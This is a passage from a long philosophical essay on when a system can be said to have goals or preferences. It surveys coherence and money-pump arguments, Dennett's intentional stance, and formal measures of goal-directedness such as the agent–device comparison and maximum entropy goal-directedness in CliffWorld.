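| 2 | C and $1 | B | $98 |
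| 3 | B and $1 | A | $97 |

After 33 rounds the chooser holds A and has $1 left. The chooser spends it on one more trade and ends up with C. A rival who ranks A above B above C refuses the first offer and keeps A and the full $100. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that we can model well as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way.

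The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to the move from step 3 to step 4. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply, reduces his objection to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system can look like a maximiser without being goal-directed. The twitching robot looks like a maximiser, and nobody can exploit it because it never trades. The reply accepts this logic but argues that Shah has missed an important connection between the axioms and goals.

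Shah's point also affects step 1. The chooser in the table has suffered a loss only if holding A with $97 is worse than holding A with $100. If the chooser wanted the three trades themselves, there was no loss. So anyone who uses a money pump is assuming that the chooser cares about things like stamps and money, not about whole histories. The argument has some force given that assumption, but the step from the axioms to goals depends mostly on the assumption.

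Grace gives the best reply, pointing out that Shah's objection concerns what is logically possible, whereas we mostly want to know what is likely. Pressure toward coherence could make some behaviour much more common without making any behaviour impossible. She also argues that the pressure acts on a system's internals as well as its behaviour. Her example is a shopping assistant that buys its user a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for something no better than the $5 membership, wasting $52 a year.

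Suppose the assistant actually wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, but weighs the two inconsistently from one choice to the next. It then has a reason to change, even if an observer could explain these purchases by supposing that it likes talking to the gym's sales program. Grace expects such a system to end up with preferences close to its original ones, but less conflicted. For example, a creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, rather than come to want one particular sequence of red and blue.

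This is a good reply to Shah, but it assumes that the system already has preferences distinct from its behaviour. Grace accepts that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. She also does not know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's lotteries. So the coherence argument may give us reason to expect something with rough, conflicting preferences to become more consistent, but it cannot establish whether the twitching robot has any preferences.

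### Preferences with gaps

Shah grants that capable systems will satisfy the axioms, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that they must satisfy completeness. The usual argument for completeness is another money pump. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits the most extensive version to Gustafsson (2022), who then uses completeness to argue for the other three axioms.

Suppose a woman owns a painting and $100, and cannot rank the painting against a certain violin. Adding $100 to either one would not change that. A dealer offers her the violin for the painting, and since she does not prefer either, she may accept. Later the dealer offers the painting back for the violin and $100. She cannot rank these options either, so she may accept again. She then has the painting and no money, which she ranks below the painting and $100 she started with.

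Thornley replies that she loses only if she ignores what she has already given up. Suppose her rule is never to accept an option she ranks below one she has turned down. She turned down the painting with $100 when she made the first trade, so she now refuses the painting without the $100. She keeps the violin and her $100, and the dealer cannot exploit her even though she still cannot rank the two objects. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) formalized such a rule, and that many decision theorists accept that rationality does not require completeness.

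The rule doesn't fill the gap in the woman's preferences. She now acts as if she prefers the violin to the painting without the $100, but only because of her earlier trade. If she had started with the violin and $100, she could have bought the painting without breaking the rule. We can describe her preferences as complete if we treat her history as part of the outcome, but we used the same device to give the cyclic chooser a utility function.

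A more serious reply is that a chooser with gaps in its preferences may miss out on gains. Imagine that Ana and Ben share a flat with white walls and repaint only if both agree. Ana ranks blue above white above green, and Ben ranks green above blue above white. As a household they prefer blue to white, but they cannot rank green against either. A decorator offers to paint the walls green in the morning, and will offer blue in the afternoon to anyone with green walls. Ana vetoes green, so the walls stay white, although both would rather have blue. They would do better to agree in advance that Ana will accept green and Ben will then accept blue. This agreement gives the household a complete ranking, with blue above green above white, so a chooser with gaps seems to have an incentive to fill them.

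However, Ana and Ben need such an agreement only if they know that both offers are coming, and in that case they can accept the two offers as a package without committing to a ranking for every future occasion. If they do not know, they will not notice what they have missed, so the loss will not prompt them to change. The reply is strongest where a designer or a training process might shape the chooser beforehand for the offers it will face. Completeness would then come from how the system was made, and we would need evidence about that process to predict whether the system's preferences are complete.

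*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Camara (2022) that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical amount of computation is enough to make choices that satisfy the axioms. A capable system with limited time might do better to tolerate some incoherence if opportunities to exploit it are rare.

### States, simplicity and other constraints

If the triviality argument depends on letting utilities range over histories, an obvious remedy is to allow only utilities over *states* of the world, meaning how things are at a given time. We could then no longer reward the robot for the twitching itself. If the room is in the same state after a left twitch as after a right one, no utility function over states of the room would favour the robot's sequence of twitches over any other.

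This remedy excludes too much. People want to keep promises, and whether someone has kept a promise depends on what they said earlier. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses this example against reward functions that score one state and action at a time. We could add a record of past promises to the description of the state, but then we could also add a record of past twitches. The state may contain a record of twitches even if we don't add one. If the robot's arms leave marks in the dust on the floor, the exact pattern of marks is a state of the room, and a utility function can give 1 to that pattern and 0 to every other.

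The remedy of limiting utilities to states also excludes too little. When a rock rolls to the bottom of a hill, being at the bottom is a state of the world, so we could say the rock wanted to be there. If it had stopped on a ledge halfway down, we could say it wanted to be on the ledge. The remedy still lets us choose the state after we have seen where the rock stops.

Another remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions. A list of what the robot does in every situation would be very long, whereas "checkmate is best" is short and accounts for a huge variety of moves. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity alone is not enough. They asked how an observer could work out what a person wants, given that people make systematic mistakes. They divided the person into a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which contains all the person's skills and biases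 and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation would not help. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because we can always pair it with a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three degenerate pairs:

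- a planner that produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the reward just described.

The second pair is the triviality construction again. To compare pairs for simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. From any pair that fits, we can recover π by applying the planner to the reward. From π we can build each degenerate pair with a few more instructions. So for every pair (p, R) that fits,

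K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is small in any programming language that can express a handful of basic operations briefly. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest.

For example, a chess program that searches every line of play for a forced win has a short description, even if no computer could finish running it. The reward function "1 for making the move that this program would make, 0 for any other" adds only one line to that description. The made-up reward seemed complicated only because we imagined writing it out as a list.

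Reversing a reward makes little difference to simplicity either. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and the pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour as well as (p, R) does and is about as simple. As far as simplicity goes, a chess champion might be someone who longs to lose and gets everything backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any reasonable account of a human being is more complicated than the degenerate ones. If they are right, preferring simpler accounts would lead us to the wrong answer. Their main evidence is that people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next, so a reasonable account contains information that the policy does not. Their proof that we cannot use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite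 does not depend on this claim.

Other penalties may work better than a general penalty on complexity. For example, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) looks for policies that do well under sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. The made-up reward is not sparse, because it rewards some action in every situation. But preferring sparse rewards already assumes something about what goals are like.

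The remaining remedy is to add constraints that do not come from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes one such assumption, *resource rationality*, which holds that people make good use of limited time and memory. This makes the perverse chess champion unlikely, since defeating one's own purposes so reliably would be a strange use of scarce effort. It also allows us to infer what people want even when their plans fail. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea, but thought it extremely difficult to carry out and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

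Even if resource rationality works for people, it does not help us decide whether a rock or a robot has preferences, because assuming that a system uses its resources well already assumes that it has a goal. We would be taking for granted that the system is an agent and asking only which agent it is. A theorem that Levine describes has a similar limit. If we know what an agent values, we can infer much of its model of the world from how its choices change when we alter its environment. But we cannot infer both the model and the goal from behaviour alone.

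### What the preference condition must add

The function U cannot explain why the robot twitches, because we derived the ranking from the twitches. The preference condition therefore excludes nothing unless it requires a ranking that we can specify without first listing the system's outputs, and some fact about the system that makes this ranking the right one to ascribe.

On the mentalist reading, that fact is an internal state, and one useful way to check for it is to see whether the preference can be reversed without changing the rest of the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the capacity to have a goal as the ability to choose arbitrarily "between this goal and its negation", and infers that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state that keeps track of the choice. Stockfish has something of this kind. If a programmer reversed the sign of every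 value it gives to positions, including wins and losses, and left the search alone, the program would play to lose. The twitching robot has no such state to reverse, so we would have to replace its whole policy to give it the opposite preference.

This check does not entirely rule out the champion who longs to lose. Someone could still insist that Stockfish's values represent what it hates and that its search perversely pursues it. To rule this out, we have to say that a state that leads a system to choose winning moves is, for that reason, a preference for winning. Functionalists already accept this, because they define a preference by its causal role.

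A defender of the behavioural reading doesn't have to look inside the system, but does have to require more than a fit with past behaviour. The outcome we say the system wants must also account for what the system does in circumstances we did not use to identify that outcome. "A room at 20 degrees" does this for a thermostat, since we can predict from it that the heater will come on when someone opens a window in January. With the robot's ranking, we would have to watch the robot in the new circumstances before we could say what it wanted there.

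## Predicting a system by its aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of desire on predictions like the one about the thermostat and the open window. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. Other researchers have since turned this idea into calculations that we can use to check which systems qualify as wanting something.

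### The three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone might predict the next move of a chess computer. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances:

- *The physical stance.* We predict from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. For a chess computer this would mean tracing the effects of every input until a move came out, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The stance is most useful when something has gone wrong, as when we predict that an unplugged computer will not reply.
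- *The design stance.* We assume that each part will do its job. Someone who has the chess program can follow its instructions, and someone who has never looked inside a typewriter can still expect the bell to ring near the margin.
- *The intentional stance.* We assume that the machine has certain goals and certain information, and that it will do whatever is most rational given both. An opponent supposes that the computer wants checkmate and knows the position, and then looks for its best move.

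By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The intentional stance still worked, but it is riskier, because a prediction fails if the program has a weakness or the person predicting can't find the best move. Hardly anyone now plays well enough to predict Stockfish's individual moves, though we can all predict that it will beat us. We can sometimes predict an outcome from a system's aims even when we can't predict the outputs that lead to it.

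People also take the intentional stance toward animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese. We have to ascribe beliefs as well as desires to predict this, since a mouse that mistook the cat for a cushion might choose the other hole. The intentional stance is less useful for the noise filter, because we can compute all its outputs exactly from its formula, but we can't tell from "it wants a clean signal" whether it averages five readings or ten.

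The useful stance depends on who is predicting. Dennett said that a chess computer's opponent, programmer and repairer can each take a different stance without contradicting one another. He also thought it misguided to worry about whether the computer *really* has desires, because we would make the same predictions if we called them something else.

### Real patterns or useful fictions

Although that answer makes wants sound like convenient fictions, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that they are more than that. If they were only fictions, the preference condition would describe observers and not systems. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, even if nobody has thought of it. For example, in a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, ten black dots might alternate with ten white ones to form vertical bars.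 A complete list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. "Ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter, even with a list of a few dots that random noise has flipped. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the complete list.

To apply this to wants, Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Every cell follows the same rule. If exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it is on at the next step; otherwise it is off. People have proved that one can build a general-purpose computer out of such cells, so one could also build a chess player. An observer could predict this player perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. Another observer could assume that the player is trying to win and find its likely next move by thinking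 about chess. The second method takes far less work, but it succeeds only because of how the cells are arranged.

Dennett compares beliefs and desires to centres of gravity, abstract points that help us predict how objects will balance and fall. We could also define the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost, but nobody could predict anything from it. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, a Spanish journal article, he replied similarly to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In Dennett's reply, a visitor from space who could compute every local chain of physical causes, but never took the intentional stance, would miss something real.

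Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard, holding that beliefs and desires are real only if the same pattern also appears as structures in the brain. Dennett replied that many small processes can produce an orderly pattern without containing a copy of it, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing any representation of them. Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. That view makes it hard to explain why we predict people so much better from their wants than from their star signs. Dennett observed that astrologers see patterns too, but that people have got rich from those patterns only by selling them to others.

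Dennett also answers the worry that a pattern in behaviour cannot cause that behaviour, and so cannot satisfy the "because" in the shaping condition. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" in English will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by will matter much more than the colour of its lettering. Dennett concludes that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. The example shows that beliefs make a difference to action in List's sense, but it does not show whether the pattern itself makes the difference or some state in people's heads that produces the pattern.

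### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a way to calculate which stance to take towards a system. They call a system a *device* when it is described directly by its input-output rule, and an *agent* when it is described by the function it optimises. Every system can be described both ways, so they compare how probable each kind of description makes the system's observed behaviour.

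The observer starts with a set of possible devices d and a set of possible utility functions u, and gives each a weight w, so that the weights in each set add up to one. Then

P(outputs | inputs, device) = Σ w(d) · P(outputs | inputs, d)

P(outputs | inputs, agent) = Σ w(u) · P(outputs | inputs, u)

where an agent with utility function u usually takes the best action for u but sometimes slips. If the observer initially considers the two kinds of description equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

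P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

with "behaviour" standing for the outputs given the inputs.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They moved a triangle along various paths and calculated how well describing it as a device or as an agent accounted for each path. A device reacts only to its last move and to whether a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons is directly in front of it. This makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules for a device. An agent has one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

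The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better account.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
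| Toward one balloon, then away to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (probability 0.92) |

The difference of 6.85 for the direct path to the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds for the roundabout path to the blue balloon are about 98,000 to 1. The roundabout path is stronger evidence of a goal because the blue balloon is hard to reach just by reacting to nearby cells.

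Two of the results depend heavily on which agents the observer considers. The path that changes direction scores 30.30 only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t. For agents that cannot switch, the score is 92.14, and the device description scores better. For the wall-follower, the four candidate goals did not include avoiding walls. The calculation shows that reaching a balloon explains its path poorly, but does not test whether another goal would explain it well.

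Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples, without calculating anything. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics works better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing program. The Go program AlphaGo contains a *policy network*, which can choose strong moves from the current position without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think the intentional stance can suit a system even if it only reacts.

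But "it wants to win at Go" is short only because it leaves out the work of finding good moves. One possible device consists of a general planner together with the goal of winning. If we weight devices by program length alone, the agent description can therefore beat the device description by no more than the fixed length of the planner's program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Agents would still not be penalised for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Whether the policy network counts as an agent therefore depends on how we set these penalties. We also can't carry out the full comparison, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go.

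### How goal-directed is a mouse?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, which measures how goal-directed something is rather than the probability that it is an agent. In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and takes a step. Suppose the mouse steps toward the cheese with probability 0.8.

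1. *Choose the variables.* Let S be the position of the cheese, D the mouse's move, and T whether it gets the cheese.
2. *Suppose a utility function.* Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
3. *Predict what a system with this aim would do at each level of success.* Many policies may achieve the same expected utility, so we take the most random of them, in order to assume nothing about the system beyond its aim and its success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

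   π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

   where the sum runs over all available moves d′. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. The larger β is, the more reliably the mouse takes the better move.
4. *Find the value of β that best predicts the actual behaviour.* The score of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the moves the mouse made.
5. *Subtract the score of pure guessing.*

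In one formula, where n is the number of available moves,

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

If there are several decisions, we add up the terms for each of them before taking the maximum.

The best prediction for our mouse also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average score is

0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50

A guesser who gives each direction a probability of one half scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, its aim predicts its moves perfectly, so the prediction scores 0 and the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.69. A mouse that moves at random has a goal-directedness of 0.

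We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. If we watched the 0.8 mouse make twenty separate choices, the evidence would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over pure chance by about 47 to 1. More decisions provide more evidence, so the maximum score rises with the number of decisions. It also rises with the number of options in each decision.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change MEG, because β adjusts to compensate. They also prove that a system always scores 0 for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2, because MEG does not distinguish pursuing an aim from thwarting it. This is the same problem as the chess champion who wants to lose. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple remedy would be to make the score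 negative if the system does worse than chance.

If we don't know what a system might be aiming at, we can score it against a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the system must score at least as high for tomorrow as for next week. This is because we can value each state of tomorrow by what it is likely to lead to. The result helps anyone looking for distant aims, since evidence of them will appear early. It also means we cannot infer from a high score whether the system wants an outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else.

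### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the system one square further up than its move would take it. The system receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

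In one experiment, researchers mixed increasing amounts of random movement into the best policy. With 10% random moves, MEG was 2.4 for the reward they had set and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function they could find. With 50% random moves these scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1. We would expect a measure of goal-directedness to fall in this way, but 2.4 is surprisingly low for a system that acts correctly nine times out of ten. This is probably because MEG assumes that a goal-directed system will rarely make serious mistakes, whereas this system was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else.

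In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. The best policy's score for the actual reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. They describe this as a decline and explain it by saying that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, but the increase at four squares does not fit the trend. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between about 32 and 35, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower aim than its reward specified.

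MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits of MEG. To calculate it, we must be able to run different policies in the environment, and the computation may be impractical for large systems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different parts of the environment. The most important limit is that the score depends on which variables we choose. Any deterministic policy scores the maximum relative to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions, as with the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. Measuring only effects in the environment avoids this problem, but the score may be misleadingly low if we leave out the effect the system cares about.

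### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They first imagine the mouse's grid without cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so we cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement is again as successful as any other.

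MEG is zero in both cases as long as we define success as getting the cheese or ending up in the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this about the missing cheese, but add that no behaviour could score above zero there, so MEG rates all behaviours as equally goal-directed. This is not a defect in a measure of evidence, because if nothing the mouse does could affect the outcome, we cannot learn from its success whether it wanted that outcome.

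MEG does have a different problem when the cheese is missing. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid presumably wants cheese, and we could predict its search by assuming it expects to find some. MEG cannot represent this false expectation, because it bases its predictions on how the environment actually works. For the same reason, it would count Sam's mouthful of wasabi as evidence that Sam likes wasabi.

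Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now, claim it for later, or just stop being hungry. We can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested. This shows that the content of the mouse's want may be partly indefinite, not that the mouse wants nothing, just as people who want a drink often have no view about which glass it should come in.

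Adding a second mouse makes the measurement harder. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it may have to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while the other may be reasoning about the first. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They trained a classifier to identify, from the weights of up to 1,000 small networks, which of two tasks each had learned. It did no better than chance, so they doubt that looking inside a system will help.

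They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that if we probe for intentional behaviour we will of course find it. But how well a model fits a system is an objective matter, since anyone who uses the same variables and utility function will get 0.19 for the mouse. Orseau and colleagues looked for goals in the circling triangle and found that the device description was better, which counts against the second claim.

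### Goals and beliefs together

Predicting the mouse in the empty grid requires a mathematical account that includes beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system's goals and beliefs together as an imagined environment, which responds to the system's actions with sensory inputs and sometimes produces a success signal that the system cannot detect. We may ascribe the goals and beliefs to the system if its policy gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The environment does not have to be real, so we can ascribe to the searching mouse a belief in cheese that is not there.

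But this freedom brings back the triviality problem. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some imagined environment. We can always suppose the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chances of success. They consider this a challenge for anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, hopes to detect agents from behaviour, and they say their framework cannot yet identify which ascriptions are better than others.

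One example shows how closely goals and beliefs are connected. With probability 0.9, a system succeeds at its first step and enters environment X, where it would have to do A to succeed again. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y, where it has to do B to succeed. It cannot tell X from Y. Since it needs only one success, its choice matters only in Y, so it should do B. An observer who did not know that one success was enough might conclude that the system believed it was probably in Y.

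In 2026 Levine gave two mathematical definitions of goals and beliefs. Both begin with a *world-model*, which specifies what the system would observe in each state of the world and how its actions would change that state. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states, which the system updates as it makes observations. The world-model may be wrong. For example, a delivery drone's map might mark a highway as the drone's destination.

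On one definition, a goal is a utility function over whole courses of events, and the system chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The other comes from theoretical neuroscience and treats a goal as a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to those the system would like to receive. The system then chooses a policy π that makes the following quantity, called *expected free energy*, as small as possible:

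F(π) = Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x)

Each sum runs over time steps, x is the observation at that step, and z is the state of the world. The first term measures how surprising the expected observations would be if g were a forecast. The second is the information the system expects to gain about the world.

Levine's example is a creature whose g puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Suppose g gives 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold, and that on a winter walk the creature would feel cold with probability 0.8 without a coat and 0.1 with one. If we ignore the information term, the walk scores 1.86 without a coat and 0.33 with one. The creature chooses the option with the lower score, so it puts on its coat, which makes the "forecast" in g more likely to come true.

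If the utility of each observation is log g(x), minimising the first term alone is the same as maximising expected utility. The information term adds a direct preference for learning. Together, g and the information term answer an old objection to such theories, that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprises would settle in a dark, quiet room.

The function g ranks only what the system observes, so we cannot use it to ascribe a preference for twitching to a robot that does not sense its own arms. But g also leaves out wants that people plainly have, such as a parent's wish that a child flourish after the parent's death. And if a system's goal is a certain thermometer reading, a faulty thermometer that gives that reading satisfies the goal just as fully as an accurate one. The preference condition concerns outcomes in the world, so a utility function over courses of events fits it better.

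Neither definition identifies a given system's goals and beliefs. But Levine gives an example of how we can infer an agent's world-model from its choices if we know what it values. The agent chooses between two medical treatments, and a hidden condition determines which works. If we know the agent wants to cure the patient, we can vary the probability of the condition and see at what probability the agent switches treatments. Suppose treatment A can work only if the patient has the condition and B only if not, and the agent switches from B to A when the probability reaches 0.6. At that point the two treatments must seem equally good to the agent, so it is acting as if 0.6 times A's success rate in patients with the condition equals 0.4 times B's success rate in patients without it. This means the agent is acting as if B's rate is 1.5 times A's.

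### Does a frame of reference leave a fact of the matter?

All these methods require an observer to choose something, such as a set of goals, a list of variables or a penalty on complexity. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice:

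- *Boundary.* We can count a stick as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings.
- *Source of action.* Whether a causal model identifies a system as the source of its actions can depend on which variables we put in the model.
- *Goal.* We could say that a broken thermostat whose output never changes has the goal of producing that output, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
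- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a *reference frame*. They say their argument is purely philosophical so far, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

Physicists also use the term "frame" when they describe motion. A passenger sitting in a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both speeds are objective, and we can convert one into the other. Similarly, if agency depends on a frame, the question "is this an agent?" is incomplete until we specify one, but it can still have an answer once we do.

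Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Their examples show that several frames are available, but not that all are equally good. Saying that the broken thermostat wants to produce its one output doesn't help us predict anything beyond what we could predict from knowing that it is stuck. They themselves suggest predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames.

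We can also check how much a verdict depends on our starting assumptions. Someone who watched the triangle go straight to the magenta balloon would still call it a device only if they had started with odds of more than 940 to 1 against its being an agent. For the random path, someone who started with odds of 12 to 1 in favour of an agent would reach the opposite verdict from Orseau and colleagues. The first verdict is therefore much less sensitive to the starting odds than the second. Changes in the set of possible agents can matter more, as they did for the path that switched balloons.

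The hard cases arise when two good frames disagree and we cannot convert one into the other. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both predict her well over the long run and dismiss occasional failures as noise, but they sometimes disagree about what she will do, even in important matters. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejects the comparison because the two scales never lead to conflicting predictions about the weather. He concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

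This conclusion applies only if neither observer can improve their record by learning from the other. Dennett accepts that we can show many interpretations to be wrong, and Brown and Jones agree about most of what Ella wants. Their case is a reason to think that some questions about wants have no answer, but it is not a reason to think that it is up to us whether Ella wants anything. Someone who holds the mentalist reading could add that a state inside Ella might settle even the questions on which Brown and Jones are tied.

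The image classifier shows how much can depend on the frame even when prediction goes very well. Suppose a classifier chooses among 1,000 labels and is always right. If we take its aim to be a correct label, its MEG score is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for every picture, ten times the score of the perfect mouse. We can also predict its labels far more easily by looking at the pictures than by tracing its calculations. But whether a label is correct depends only on the label and the picture, not on any effect the label has. If we count only effects beyond the output as outcomes, we have to ask what the label brings about, which depends on what the classifier is connected to.

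## Feedback, and adapting when effects change

A thermostat's output changes the temperature of the room, and that temperature becomes its next input. Engineers call this kind of loop *feedback*. An image classifier typically has no such loop, because its labels go to a screen or a file and don't affect its later inputs. During the Second World War, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer proposed that feedback is what makes behaviour purposeful. Their proposal explains how a machine can steer toward an outcome, but such a machine can fail badly if its outputs start to have different effects. Some researchers now think that agents are distinguished by how they respond to such a change.

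### Purpose as error correction

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They held that only some machines are purposeful. A clockmaker has a purpose in building a clock, but the clock's hands do not move toward any particular final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is purposeful in its own operation. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

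The torpedo differs from the gun in having *negative feedback*, which means that its remaining error controls its behaviour and its corrections reduce that error. A temperature controller works in the same way. An ordinary thermostat only switches a heater on or off, but suppose a controller runs a heat pump, which can either warm a room or cool it. At each step the controller closes half the gap between the room's temperature and a target of 20 degrees. If T(t) is the temperature at step t, then

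T(t+1) = T(t) + k · (20 − T(t))

with k = ½. A room that starts at 16 degrees goes to 18, then 19, then 19.5. If someone briefly opens a window and the temperature drops to 15, the next two readings are 17.5 and 18.75. The controller does this without a plan or a forecast.

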